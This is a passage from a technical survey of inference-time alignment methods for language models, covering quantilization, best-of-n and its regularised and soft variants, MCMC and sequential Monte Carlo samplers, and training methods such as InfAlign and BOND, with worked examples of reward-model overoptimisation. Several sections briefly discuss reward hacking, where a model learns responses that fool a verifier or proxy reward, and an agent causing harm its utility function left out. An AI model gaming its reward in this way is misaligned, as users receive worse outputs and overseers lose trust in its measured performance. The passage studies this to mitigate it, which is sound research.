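The top-fraction rule is older than language-model alignment. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed it in 2015 for artificial agents in general, under the name quantilization. A quantilizer ranks actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q of some base distribution, such as the actions a human might take (MIRI, *New paper*, 2015). Sriraman and Block's rule is a quantilizer with the reference model as the base distribution and q = 1/M.

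Taylor was concerned about utility functions that leave out something the designers care about. MIRI gives the example of an agent that is told to make money on the stock market and might cause a crash because nobody told it not to. Taylor's bound applies to any harm the utility function omits. If a quantilizer samples from the top fraction q of the base distribution, its expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. Sampling from the top 10% can therefore increase expected harm at most tenfold, and sampling from the top 1% at most a hundredfold.

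The bound follows directly from the cap on density ratios. For any harm h(y) that is never negative,

E_π[ h(y) ] = E_π_ref[ w(y) h(y) ] ≤ (1/q) × E_π_ref[ h(y) ]

This limit holds even if nobody has identified or measured the harm. If the reference model writes something dangerous once in 10,000 responses, the top-twentieth rule does so at most once in 500. In the example, the top-quarter rule returns D 4% of the time, exactly four times the original rate. Taylor also shows that quantilizers are optimal among strategies with this kind of limit on harm.

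A quantilizer inherits the faults of its base distribution. If the reference model is harmful 10% of the time, the bound is useless for q = 0.1. The forum post *When to use quantilization* gives the intuition for trusting the base distribution anyway, which is that teachers may forget to penalise some failures but should at least remember the ones they often commit themselves. This is more plausible for a careful human demonstrator than for a language model trained on internet text.

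MIRI lists two further weaknesses: repeated games and settings where ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. Repetition would also weaken the cap in chunk-level search, where the effect would compound with every chunk.

### Rewarding candidates that resemble the others

Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues (2025), in *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment*, keep the maximisation and change the score. Their method, MBR-BoN, returns the candidate with the highest

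r(y) + β × (average similarity between y and the candidates)

An unusual response resembles few of the others, so it needs a higher reward to be selected. As Hsu, Lei and Chen note in *Best-of-Tails* (2026), this corresponds to a penalty on Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move, with similar responses treated here as close together. Neither KL nor chi-squared divergence takes the responses' content into account.

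The method must compare every pair of candidates, or 4,950 pairs for N = 100, and β needs tuning to the scales of both the reward and the similarity measure. It also still picks the highest-scoring candidate. Suppose in the example similarity is 1 for identical responses and 0 otherwise. With many candidates, the average similarity is then close to π_ref(y), and the method returns D every time if β is below 5.6, C if it is between 5.6 and 6.5, and A if it is higher. A better similarity measure might widen the useful range of β, but more samples would still push the output towards a single response. Sriraman and Block judge that the theoretical guarantees of this method and the other regularised variants they review are not substantially better than those of best-of-n.

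### What caution gives up

A limit on density ratios restricts rare successes as well as rare mistakes. Suppose a model writes a correct proof of a hard theorem once in 10,000 attempts, and a reliable checker gives correct proofs a reward of 1 and everything else 0. Best-of-20,000 returns a correct proof 86% of the time. The top-quarter rule does so at most once in 2,500 times, even with a million candidates, and the chi-squared rule with β = 0.5 does so about once in 3,300. Both rules can find the proof with a much larger M or a much smaller β, but they then lose most of their protection against errors.

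Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their method may be too conservative when the reward model is good. On one GSM8K question they examined, ArmoRM scored the best correct responses above every incorrect one, so a large n could only help. MIRI likewise says agents of this kind would reduce both the benefits and the risks of powerful AI.

Hsu and colleagues try to avoid the choice by setting the penalty separately for each prompt. Their method, Best-of-Tails, scales rewards to lie between 0 and 1 and picks one of the N candidates at random with weights

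[ 1 + (α − 1) r(y)/t ]^(1/(α − 1))

where t is a constant that controls how strongly the weights favour high scores. As α approaches 1, the weights become exponential, as with a KL penalty. At α = 2 they are linear, as with a chi-squared penalty.

The software chooses α from the scores near the top of the batch. It models the share of responses within u of the maximum reward as u^(1/κ), so a large κ means that many responses come close to the maximum. The share within 0.1 of the maximum is 79% for κ = 10 and one in ten billion for κ = 0.1. The software estimates κ from the highest √N scores using the Hill estimator, a standard statistic, and then sets α = 1 + κ/(κ + κ₀), where κ₀ is typically the median κ across prompts.

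Hsu and colleagues call a large κ a heavy tail, whereas *Catastrophic Goodhart* uses the term for rare but enormous scores. They argue that when many responses score near the top, strong weighting adds distortion for little gain, so a cautious α close to 2 is best. When high scores are rare, only exponential weights can pick them out. The argument compares upper bounds on regret for the two kinds of weighting, not the regret itself.

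The Best-of-Tails experiments used GSM8K, MMLU and MATH, with three reference models and four reward models, and raised N from 1 to 1,024. As N grew, the accuracy of best-of-n and its softened version typically rose and then fell. The chi-squared method levelled off early, while Best-of-Tails reached a higher peak accuracy without the later decline. A test on human-preference data, with a second reward model as the true reward, showed the same pattern.

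The comparison with the chi-squared penalty may not be entirely fair. At α = 2 the weights are 1 + r/t, with no threshold to solve for, so even the worst candidate has some chance of being selected. These weights match the chi-squared optimum only when β exceeds the average reward, which is a strong penalty when rewards range from 0 to 1. If the baseline used these weights, that could partly explain why it levelled off.

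Best-of-Tails adds almost no computation, but the developer has to set t, κ₀ and the number of top scores to use. Hsu and colleagues warn that the estimate of κ is noisy with fewer than about 50 candidates and can be wrong when the scores have several separate peaks. The estimate uses only proxy rewards, so on a prompt where high scores are rare, the method weights them exponentially whether they belong to correct proofs or to responses like D.

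## Sampling from the penalised optimum instead of maximising

The rules in the previous section limit drift by replacing the KL penalty with a stricter one. A search method can also keep the KL penalty and sample its answer from the tilted distribution, the exact optimum of the penalised objective. Extra computation then brings the output closer to a target that β fixes in advance, whereas in best-of-n, increasing n changes the target itself.

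### Rejection sampling

Rejection sampling draws from the tilted distribution exactly. The software

1. draws a response y from the reference model and scores it;
2. accepts it with probability exp((r(y) − r_max)/β), where r_max is the highest possible reward;
3. returns y if it accepts, and otherwise starts again.

The first step produces y with probability π_ref(y), and the second accepts it with probability proportional to exp(r(y)/β), so the accepted responses follow π_tilt. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) warns that many papers call best-of-n "rejection sampling", although it is a different procedure.

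In the four-response example at β = 0.8, the sampler accepts A 2% of the time, B 8%, C 29% and D always. It needs 9.9 draws on average, which is also D's density ratio. These two numbers are always equal because both are exp(r_max/β)/Z, which *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) gives as the largest density ratio of a tilted distribution.

The method therefore needs many draws per sample when β is small. If nearly all responses score 0 and a very rare one scores R, Z is close to 1 and the expected number of draws is close to exp(R/β). With R = 1 and β = 0.05, that is 485 million draws. The method also requires a value for r_max. If the developer knows only that no reward in the earlier example exceeds 10, one sample takes about 18,000 draws instead of ten.

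### Soft best-of-n

Soft best-of-n samples a fixed number n of responses from the reference model and picks one at random, with probability proportional to exp(r(y)/β). *Q-Probe* (2024) uses this rule with a small learned scorer and describes it as approximating rejection sampling while keeping the running time predictable.

If β is very large, every candidate is equally likely to be selected and the output follows the reference model. If β approaches zero with n fixed, the rule becomes best-of-n. If n grows with β fixed, the output approaches the tilted distribution. The table shows this last case for the four-response example at β = 0.8.

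| n | Probability of D | KL from reference model (nats) | True reward | KL of tilted distribution from output | Upper bound on that KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 0 | 1.67 | 0.57 | 1.01 |
| 4 | 0.031 | 0.22 | 2.13 | 0.11 | 0.36 |
| 16 | 0.066 | 0.45 | 2.25 | 0.011 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.092 | 0.55 | 2.23 | 0.0003 | 0.017 |
| no limit | 0.099 | 0.57 | 2.22 | 0 | 0 |

At n = 100, ordinary best-of-n has drifted 2.87 nats from the reference model and its true reward has fallen to 1.10. The soft version's true reward has levelled off at about twice that. At small n, however, the soft version does worse than ordinary best-of-n, which has a true reward of 2.41 at n = 4.

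The bound in the last column comes from Verdun, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment*. They prove that

KL(π_tilt‖π_soft) ≤ log(1 + V/n)

where V is the variance of exp(r/β) under the reference model divided by its squared mean, 1.74 in the example. The actual divergence there is much smaller than the bound and falls faster than 1/n.

When rewards lie between 0 and 1, the result guarantees a divergence of at most ε if β is at least 1/log(1 + 4nε). For ε = 0.1, the smallest β this covers is 0.27 with 100 samples, and it only falls to 0.17 with 1,000. Verdun and colleagues also show that the expected proxy reward falls short of the tilted distribution's by at most a fraction M/(M + n), where M + 1 is the largest density ratio the tilt could produce. Soft best-of-n therefore needs samples on the same scale as rejection sampling to come close to the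 optimum.

Aminian and colleagues bound the drift from the reference model. For rewards between 0 and R,

KL(π_soft‖π_ref) ≤ log( n / (1 + (n−1) exp(−R/β)) )

This approaches log n as β approaches zero, as for best-of-n, but it never exceeds R/β, however large n is. Density ratios still cannot exceed n, because soft best-of-n can return only what it has drawn. At β = 0.2, the tilted distribution returns D 88.5% of the time, but only 63% of batches of 100 samples contain D.

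Finding a high-reward response by sampling is harder when responses are long. Verdun and colleagues study a simplified model in which the tokens are independent and the reward is their average score. The averages of long texts cluster tightly around the mean, so finding a response that beats it by ε takes on the order of exp(2mε²) samples or more, where m is the number of tokens. For 1,000 tokens and a gain of 0.1, that is again about 485 million. Selecting at every token avoids this exponential growth in the model, but it requires the reward model to score every token. The methods below are intended as a compromise between the two, and reuse parts of earlier responses.

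### QAlign: revising one response many times

Faria and Smith (2025), in *Sample, Don't Search*, use Markov chain Monte Carlo, a standard family of methods for sampling from distributions whose normalising constant is unknown. Their method, QAlign, starts from one response and revises it repeatedly. At each step, the software

1. picks a position in the current response y uniformly at random;
2. keeps the text before that position and has the reference model write a new ending, which gives a proposal y′;
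3. moves to y′ with probability min(1, exp((r(y′) − r(y))/β) × |y|/|y′|), and otherwise stays at y.

Here |y| is the length of y in tokens. The rule is a case of the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which ensures that moves from y to y′ are as frequent as moves back once the chain has settled into the target distribution. In general the acceptance probability would include π_ref(y′)/π_ref(y), because the target gives more weight to responses that are likely under the reference model. But the reference model also generates the proposals, so likely endings are already proposed more often, and the two effects cancel. The length ratio remains because a given position is chosen with probability 1/|y| for the move to y′ and 1/|y′| for the reverse move. Because the reference probabilities cancel, QAlign needs no token probabilities and can run on a commercial model that only returns text, provided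 the model can continue a given opening.

In the four-response example, suppose the responses have equal lengths and every step rewrites the whole text. At β = 0.8, a chain at any other response moves to D whenever the reference model proposes it, which happens once in 100 steps on average. A chain at D moves away with probability 0.091 per step, so it stays there for 11 steps on average. Over a long run it spends 9.9% of its time at D, which is exactly D's tilted probability. At β = 0.2, it stays at D for about 770 steps on average. When β is small, a chain can therefore take a very long time to reflect its target, even though it eventually converges.

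Rewriting only the ending helps preserve a good opening, but it also makes successive responses similar. In a 200-token response, only one proposal in 20 starts within the first ten tokens, so an early mistake can persist for many steps.

For questions with a definite answer, QAlign takes a majority vote over the responses the chain visited instead of returning a single draw. For open-ended tasks, it returns the response whose wording overlaps most, on average, with the others. With a long enough chain, the vote always returns the most probable answer under the tilted distribution, so the final answers vary much less than samples from that distribution would. In the example, the vote would return C for any β between 0.34 and 2.07, and D for any smaller β.

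### QAlign against best-of-n and voting

Faria and Smith first trained a reward model for mathematics and used it with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, generating up to 4,096 solutions per problem. On GSM8K, best-of-n initially did better than QAlign, but then its error rate began to rise. QAlign kept improving, while plain majority voting, which uses no reward model, soon levelled off. On GSM-Symbolic, which changes the numbers in GSM8K questions and adds irrelevant clauses, the reward model was less reliable and QAlign only matched majority voting.

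A second experiment used a general-purpose reward model with Tülu 3, an open eight-billion-parameter model. The table gives accuracy in percent with 1,024 samples per question. Weighted voting counts each independent sample in proportion to exp(r/β). The last column shows results for plain voting with a version of the model trained on preferences with DPO.

| Test | Best-of-n | Majority vote | Weighted vote | QAlign | DPO, majority vote |
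|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 31.6 | 49.4 | 53.0 | 58.0 | 55.8 |
| GSM8K | 74.3 | 86.3 | 85.2 | 87.8 | 87.9 |
| TruthfulQA | 45.3 | 43.7 | 46.1 | 51.5 | 45.4 |
| MMLU-Redux | 57.1 | 59.4 | 62.2 | 62.5 | 62.7 |
| IFEval | 59.3 | 72.6 | 49.5 | 75.4 | 76.2 |
| Average | 53.5 | 62.3 | 59.2 | 67.1 | 65.6 |

QAlign needs about half the computation for the same number of samples, because each step rewrites half a response on average. When Faria and Smith plotted average error against computation rather than number of samples, QAlign still ended with a lower error than the other methods. However, it takes longer to answer than best-of-n, because its steps have to run one after another, while best-of-n can generate all its samples at once.

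The gap of almost 14 points over best-of-n overstates the benefit of sampling from the tilted distribution. Best-of-n returns one response while QAlign takes a vote, and voting without any reward model already gains 8.8 points. Best-of-n had also passed its peak well before 1,024 samples, so a smaller n would have done better. Comparing QAlign with the two voting methods is fairer. It beats the plain vote by 4.8 points. It beats weighted voting, which has the same target but can't steer generation towards better responses, by 7.9 points, largely because of IFEval, a test of following instructions. The trained model is slightly ahead of QAlign on three of the five tests and well behind on TruthfulQA.

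Faria and Smith also estimate which β corresponds to a given n. If rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, best-of-n picks responses with about the same typical reward as a tilted distribution with β = 0.73σ at n = 10 and 0.32σ at n = 1,024. Only the typical rewards match, because the spread of best-of-n's rewards shrinks as n grows, while the tilted distribution's spread does not.

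### Sequential Monte Carlo

Sequential Monte Carlo applies the same idea during generation. It keeps a set of partial responses, extends each by a token or a chunk, and gives each a weight that depends on its reward. It then resamples the set with probability proportional to weight, whereas chunk-level beam search keeps only the top scorers. If the chunk is the whole response and the weight is exp(r/β), the procedure is soft best-of-n.

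With suitable weights, the final set of responses approaches the tilted distribution as the number of partial responses grows. The sampler needs fewer partial responses when the weights better reflect the value of the finished text. In *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024) train a network to estimate a fragment's future value, which ARGS lacks. An inaccurate estimate does less harm here than in ARGS because later weights cancel it out, so the sampler needs more samples but still approaches the same distribution. Zhao and colleagues also derive bounds that estimate the KL divergence between a sampler's output and its target in both directions, so developers can check how close the output is to the target.

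In *Sampling for Quality*, Markovic-Voronov, Zhu and colleagues (2026) estimate future value without training by having the model write two short continuations. After resampling, they use these estimates to revise low-scoring duplicates, with an accept-or-reject rule similar to QAlign's. Their target distribution also sharpens the reference model's probabilities, so it isn't the optimum of the usual KL-penalised objective.

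With Qwen2.5-7B, the full method solved 87.8% of HumanEval's programming problems and 79.0% of MATH500. A simpler version with the same rewards but no lookahead or revision solved 78.7% and 71.0%. Best-of-n solved 60.9% and 65.0%, but it ranked candidates by likelihood instead of reward, and the programming reward came from running unit tests, so the comparison with the simpler version is more informative. On a subset of 82 programming problems, the simpler version stopped improving beyond 16 partial responses, while the full method was still improving at the largest budget.

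Soft best-of-n can also run once per reasoning step. In *Multiple Importance Sampling for Guided Speculative Inference*, Rowan and Khisti (2026) use several small models to draft candidates for each step. They multiply each candidate's weight by a correction for the difference between the small models and the large reference model. The correction can't recover a step that none of the small models would ever generate. Rowan and Khisti set β to the equivalent of 0.05, where the general guarantee for soft best-of-n would require an enormous number of samples.

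### Adjusting the reference model as well

The tilted distribution takes the reference model's probabilities as they are. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, from May 2026, gives them an adjustable weight too:

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^α × exp(w × r(y))

Here w plays the role of 1/β. Setting α = 1 gives the usual tilted distribution, α = 0 removes the reference model's probabilities from the weighting, and α above 1 gives extra weight to responses that are likely under the reference model. The resulting distribution is the optimum of the KL-penalised objective with a multiple of log π_ref(y) added to the reward.

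In the example, the highest true reward for any β with α = 1 is 2.23. With α = 2 and w = 2.5, the true reward is 2.69. Squaring the probabilities makes D 361 times rarer than C instead of 19 times, so a strong tilt can favour C without making D common. The same change would also suppress a rare response whose high score was accurate.

To sample from this distribution, the software draws n responses from the reference model and applies soft best-of-n with the adjusted scores. The method extends to several models by adding their scores with separate weights, which can be negative and need not sum to one. The paper calls this a sharpened logarithmic opinion pool, or SLOP. In a generalisation of HedgeTune, the software sets the weights by gradient ascent on the average true reward over a small set of questions with known answers.

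The first experiment paired a seven-billion-parameter vision-language model with an artificial reward model whose accuracy the researchers could set. They tested the pair on ScienceQA, a set of multiple-choice questions with pictures, and used 200 questions for calibration. Sampling from the vision-language model alone gave 63.4% accuracy, and always taking its most likely answer gave 66.1%. The calibrated combination was generally at least as accurate as either model alone. When the reward model was right less than 40% of the time, roughly the rate of guessing, calibration gave it a negative weight, so answers it scored highly became less likely to be chosen.

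The second experiment used four small language models on GSM8K. One model wrote up to 200 candidates, and all four scored them by average log-likelihood per token. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over 20 to 200 candidates. "SLOP, top score" picks the candidate with the highest combined score instead of sampling, and the last column shows the strongest of several best-of-n baselines.

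| Model writing the candidates | One sample | SLOP, sampling | SLOP, top score | Best-of-n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 43.7 | 60.1 | 62.8 | 59.4 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 44.1 | 64.2 | 66.0 | 63.2 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.6 | 76.1 | 76.9 | 75.5 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.5 | 83.9 | 84.3 | 84.5 |

Picking the top-scoring candidate beat sampling in all four rows. Once the weights are calibrated against correct answers, randomness in the final choice mostly lowers accuracy. The gains over best-of-n are small, and they disappear when the strongest model, Phi-3.5, generates the candidates. Calibration gave Phi-3.5 the largest weight in every case, but a single sample from it is more accurate than any result from the pool with candidates from the other three models.

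### An exact sample can still be a bad one

These methods control how closely the output follows the tilted distribution, but that distribution may be bad when β is small. At β = 0.2 in the example, an exact sample is usually D, and the average true reward is 0.34. Soft best-of-4 with the same β averages about 2.40 because its four draws usually don't include D. Adding more samples brings the output closer to the tilted distribution, which lowers the average true reward. A developer would see it decline as it does with best-of-n, but here it would level off near 0.34.

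Aminian and colleagues describe the trade-off with a bound on soft best-of-n's regret relative to the best possible policy:

regret ≤ √ε_β × (√C_proxy + √C_true) + 2R √( ½ log(1 + (C_proxy − 1)/n) ) + β log C_true

C_proxy is one over the reference model's probability of the responses with the highest proxy reward, and C_true is the same for the true reward. In the example they are 100 and 5.3. The middle term vanishes as n grows. The last term is the loss from staying near the reference model, and it shrinks with β. But ε_β, a measure of the reward model's squared error, grows as β shrinks, from the average squared error (0.16 in the example) to the largest squared error on any response (16). Best-of-n has no last term, but its first term contains the largest squared error. Best-of-n therefore has the better bound if the reward model is perfect, but some intermediate β may have a better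 one if the reward model is poor. In a small test with a one-billion-parameter model, softening reduced the decline at large n under a weak reward model.

Huang and colleagues point out that on some problems the KL-tilted distribution falls short of the best achievable guarantee no matter how β is tuned. Their chi-squared penalty attains that guarantee.

Choosing β well also requires some knowledge of the true reward. Faria and Smith set β so that the chain accepted about half its proposals on 128 GSM8K training questions, then used the same value for all five benchmarks. This keeps the chain moving, but the acceptance rate depends on how much the proxy rewards vary, not on whether they are right. SLOP's calibration uses correct answers, so it could detect a reward model that was worse than guessing.

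## Training a model that will be searched when it is used

The searches described so far draw their candidates from a frozen reference model, but developers often run best-of-n on a model they have already trained with a KL penalty. There are then three distributions: the original reference model π_ref, the trained model π, and the responses users receive, π_out. The penalty limits how far π moves from π_ref, but it doesn't measure how far π_out is from π_ref.

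### How the two stages combine

The density ratio of a delivered response is the product of two ratios, one for each stage:

π_out(y)/π_ref(y) = [ π_out(y)/π(y) ] × [ π(y)/π_ref(y) ]

With best-of-n, the first factor is at most n. Taking logarithms and averaging over delivered responses gives

KL(π_out‖π_ref) = KL(π_out‖π) + E_out[ log( π(y)/π_ref(y) ) ]

The first term is the drift added by the search and is at most log n − (n−1)/n. The second term looks like the divergence that training penalises, but it averages over the responses delivered after search instead of the trained model's own samples. Search favours high-scoring responses, which training made more likely, so this average is usually larger than the penalised one.

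In the four-response example, suppose training reaches the tilted distribution at β = 0.8, which is 0.57 nats from the reference model. Running best-of-4 on the trained model with the same proxy reward adds 0.49 nats, but the second term is now 1.45, for a total of 1.94. The probability of D rises from 0.10 to 0.34. The average true reward is 1.96, lower than with training alone (2.22) or best-of-4 on the reference model (2.41).

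The gap can be much larger. The policy in an earlier example returns a response 1% of the time that has a one-in-a-billion chance under the reference model, yet its divergence is only 0.16 nats. If that response has the top score, best-of-100 returns it 63% of the time, and the resulting output distribution diverges from the reference model by at least 12 nats. Best-of-100 on the reference model would return it at most once in ten million runs.

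If a model imitates best-of-m perfectly, each of its responses is the best of m draws from the reference model, so the best of n such responses is the best of mn draws. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) uses this rule to design a training method. The rule also means that searching with a model trained this way can have the effect of too many draws and lower the true reward. In the example, true reward is highest at best-of-10, where it is 2.60. Best-of-10 on a model that already imitates best-of-10 is best-of-100, which has a true reward of 1.10.

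A developer with access to both models' probabilities can check for this problem by averaging log( π(y)/π_ref(y) ) over delivered responses. Adding log n − (n−1)/n to that average gives an upper bound on the total drift. In the best-of-4 case above, the bound is 2.09 nats.

### What InfAlign optimises

Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *InfAlign*, train a model for a search procedure that the developer has already chosen. Their objective is

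inference-time win rate of π over π_ref − β KL(π‖π_ref)

The inference-time win rate applies the same search to both models and compares the results. With best-of-4, for example, it compares the best of four responses from π with the best of four from π_ref.

The KL term applies to the trained model, not to the searched output. Balashankar and colleagues chose this so that the model would stay suitable for tasks that don't use this particular search. They prove that, for a simple class of models, the penalty has the same effect as continuing to train on the original supervised data while optimizing the reward.

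They also considered penalising the divergence between the two searched outputs, and noted that this would reduce to the standard alignment problem after a change of variables. Even that penalty would not include the drift caused by the search step. If π equals π_ref, the searched outputs are identical and the penalty is zero, although best-of-4 has moved the delivered responses 0.56 nats from the reference model in the example.

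The main theoretical result is that an ordinary KL-penalised problem with a transformed reward R has the same solution as the InfAlign objective. Such a reward exists because, given the optimal policy π*, we can define R(y) = β log( π*(y)/π_ref(y) ), and the tilted distribution for this reward is π* itself.

This doesn't help find π*, because the definition of R already uses it. A second theorem avoids that circular definition by showing that, at the optimum, R(y) is the rate at which the inference-time win rate changes as the model gives y more probability. The reward and the policy therefore depend on each other. One could alternate between updating the two, but the calculation is infeasible for a real language model, and there is no proof that alternating would reach the optimum.

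### Calibrating and transforming the reward

The practical method, InfAlign-CTRL, has three steps:

1. For each training prompt, draw K responses from the reference model and replace the reward of any response with the fraction of those K that it beats, counting ties as half.
2. Apply a function Φ, chosen for the search procedure, to this percentile u.
3. Train with PPO and the usual KL penalty, using Φ(u) as the reward.

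With percentiles, a developer can choose Φ in advance. If no single response has much probability, the percentiles of the reference model's responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the prompt or reward model. For searches that depend only on percentiles, such as best-of-n, the developer can therefore compare choices of Φ on a toy model whose responses are numbers in that range.

For best-of-N, the ideal Φ has slope N² F(u)^(N−1) u^(N−1), where F(u) is the share of the trained model's responses below percentile u. When training begins, F(u) = u, so for N = 4 the slope is 16u⁶. A small improvement near the top raises the reward 64 times as much as one at the median, because a median response is rarely the best of four. Without search, the slope is 1 everywhere, so the percentile itself is the right reward.

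The function e^(10u) does almost as well as the ideal one for best-of-4. Against an attacker who samples four responses and keeps the worst, −e^(−10u) is close to ideal, because the lowest-scoring responses then matter most.

Emphasising the top percentiles is risky if the reward model is least reliable there. The table shows this risk in the four-response example. In each trained case, β is set so that the trained model is 0.57 nats from the reference model, and best-of-4 then selects by proxy reward. The table reports the inference-time win rate as measured by the proxy.

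| Training reward | D before search | D after search | KL after search | Win rate | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference model) | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 2.41 |
| Proxy reward | 0.10 | 0.34 | 1.94 | 0.78 | 1.96 |
| Percentile | 0.05 | 0.18 | 1.62 | 0.73 | 2.44 |
| e^(10 × percentile) | 0.20 | 0.58 | 2.55 | 0.84 | 1.21 |

The exponential reward produces the highest win rate as measured by the proxy, but the lowest true reward. All three trained models satisfy the KL penalty equally well. Plain percentiles reduce the damage because D's percentile is only slightly higher than C's (0.995 against 0.895), however large the gap between their scores.

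### InfAlign's experiments

Balashankar and colleagues trained PaLM 2 models on helpful dialogue, harmless dialogue and summaries of Reddit posts, with K = 100. They evaluated the results with a larger reward model, which agreed with human preferences about 77% of the time, roughly as often as human raters agree with each other. The baselines were PPO with the raw reward, two methods that imitate best-of-n (BOND and BoNBoN, described below), and IPO, which trains directly on preferences.

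InfAlign-CTRL's win rate with best-of-4 was up to 3% higher than the best baseline's on helpfulness and up to 8% higher on summaries. On harmlessness, where an attacker kept the worst response, the gain was up to 5%. The best-of-n gains were larger at N = 32 than at N = 4. Models trained with e^(5u) or e^(10u) beat the baselines at N = 2, 4 and 32, so a developer doesn't need to know N exactly.

These results suggest that errors like D did not dominate in the range tested. But the judge was trained on the same preference datasets as the training reward model, so the two may share some errors. The comparisons also plot win rate against the trained model's KL divergence, and two methods with the same value can produce outputs that have drifted by very different amounts, as in the table above.

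Calibration also helped without search. With plain percentiles as the reward, the method traded off win rate against KL better than the baselines on both dialogue tasks and matched the best of them on summaries. In a separate experiment, the researchers added "Sure" to the start of preferred responses in the helpfulness training data, then added it to the rejected responses in the test data. Calibrated reward models remained more accurate than uncalibrated ones.

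### Scoring the selected response by its true reward

InfAlign uses the same proxy reward to train the model and to select among its responses. *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models* (Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues, 2024) uses a learned verifier to select the best of N responses during training, but rewards the model only if the selected answer is correct. The model therefore learns to avoid responses that fool the verifier. In the four-response example, the verifier would select D, but the model would get no reward, so training would make D less likely.

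With a two-billion-parameter Gemma model, this raised best-of-32 accuracy on competition mathematics from 26.8% to 30.8% and single-response accuracy from 22% to 26%. Ordinary reinforcement learning against the verifier did poorly, which Chow and colleagues attribute to reward hacking.

They also trained models for the case where a perfect checker makes the selection, so that one correct response out of N is enough. One version trains only on correct responses and weights each problem by

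N p^(N−1) (1−p) / (1−p^N)

where p is the model's failure rate on it. At N = 32, a problem that the model fails 95% of the time gets a weight of 0.40, while one that it fails half the time gets less than one hundred-millionth. Further training on the easier problem would be wasted, since 32 attempts already solve it almost every time. On a set of programming problems, the share solved within 16 attempts rose from 61.6% to 67.1% with this kind of training, but fell to 59.8% with ordinary reinforcement learning.

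This objective has no KL term. Balashankar and colleagues object that its optimum is therefore degenerate, and that the objective is unsuitable when the model has to keep its other abilities. The objection matters more for dialogue than for mathematics and code, where correct answers are available for training.

### Training a model to imitate best-of-n

The opposite approach is to train a model so that a single response is as good as the winner of a best-of-n search. *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (2025) groups both approaches under inference-aware training, although one is meant for models that will be used with search and the other for models that will be used without it. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) distinguishes training the model to approximate the target on its own from keeping best-of-n and training the model for it.

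Three methods from 2024 imitate best-of-n, and they differ in what they minimise. Write π_n for the best-of-n distribution. BOND minimises a weighted sum of both KL divergences,

(1 − w) KL(π_n‖π) + w KL(π‖π_n)

The first divergence is large when the model misses responses that best-of-n often returns, and fine-tuning on winning responses reduces it. The second is large when the model writes responses that best-of-n rarely returns. Reducing it amounts to reinforcement learning on the KL-penalised objective that best-of-n nearly optimises, with the log percentile as the reward. Sessa and colleagues found that w = 0.5 reduced both divergences, while using either one alone left the other higher.

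In *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*, Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2024) use PPO to minimise only KL(π‖π_n). They estimate percentiles once, from about 200 reference responses per prompt, so increasing n requires no further sampling.

Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, combine fine-tuning on the best of n responses with a term that compares the best and the worst. They prove that best-of-n raises the log odds of the best response over the worst by an average of

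(n−1) × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n−1))

when no response has much probability. For n = 8 this is about 18 nats, and the second term penalises the squared gap between the model's increase and this target. Neither term pulls the model towards the reference model. Fine-tuning alone barely improved the model. The comparison alone let the model lower the probability of both responses, provided the worst fell further, and shift the probability to very long answers.

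### Reward and divergence compared with reinforcement learning

Sessa and colleagues compared BOND with REINFORCE, a simple reinforcement learning algorithm, on a seven-billion-parameter Gemma model. They ran REINFORCE with KL coefficients of 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1. BOND achieved a higher reward at a given divergence than all four REINFORCE runs. Google used BOND to train several open models, including Gemma 1.1.

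Amini and colleagues trained GPT-2 to write positive film reviews and identified the models with the best trade-offs between reward and KL divergence. Their method produced 50% of these models, compared with 33% for PPO with a KL penalty, 10% for DPO and 7% for BoNBoN. When they used win rate instead of reward, their method again produced 50%, compared with 42% for DPO and 4% each for PPO and BoNBoN. Best-of-n itself did better than every trained model. On summaries scored by a separate reward model, their method beat PPO at low sampling temperatures and roughly matched it at high ones, but again fell short of best-of-n.

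Gui and colleagues compared BoNBoN with DPO and IPO but not with reinforcement learning. At similar win rates, those baselines nearly doubled the average response length, while BoNBoN changed it little. The estimated KL divergence did not reflect this difference in length, which is a reason not to rely on KL alone to measure drift.

The film-review and Gemma comparisons measure the reward used in training, so they show that imitation raises that proxy efficiently but not whether it improves true quality. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that imitation also resists reward hacking better, because the log percentile depends only on how responses rank and penalizes bad responses more than it rewards excellent ones.

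### What a search loses when it becomes weights

A model trained to imitate best-of-n generates one response per request instead of n. Best-of-n guarantees that density ratios are at most n for every prompt, but the trained model does not have this guarantee. Training also changes shared weights, which risks problems such as forgetting.

The developer also loses the ability to choose n for each request. BOND partly avoids choosing n by training in rounds. In each round, the model learns to imitate best-of-2 applied to a recent version of itself, called the anchor. To save computation, the final version draws only two responses from the anchor and gives the model's response a reward of −log 16 if that response scores below both, and zero otherwise. A median response scores below both a quarter of the time, so its average reward is −log 2, the logarithm of its percentile. *Faster WIND* (2024)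 analyses repeated imitation of this kind as a way of solving a game and proposes a faster algorithm.

If each round worked perfectly, ten rounds would produce best-of-1,024. The upper bound on KL rises by up to 0.69 nats per round, and nothing in the procedure stops the increase. BOND can include an extra KL penalty, but it is measured from the moving anchor, so it slows the drift without limiting the total. In the four-response example, the true reward would fall from 2.60 after three rounds to 0.83 after seven, so the number of rounds should be chosen as carefully as n.

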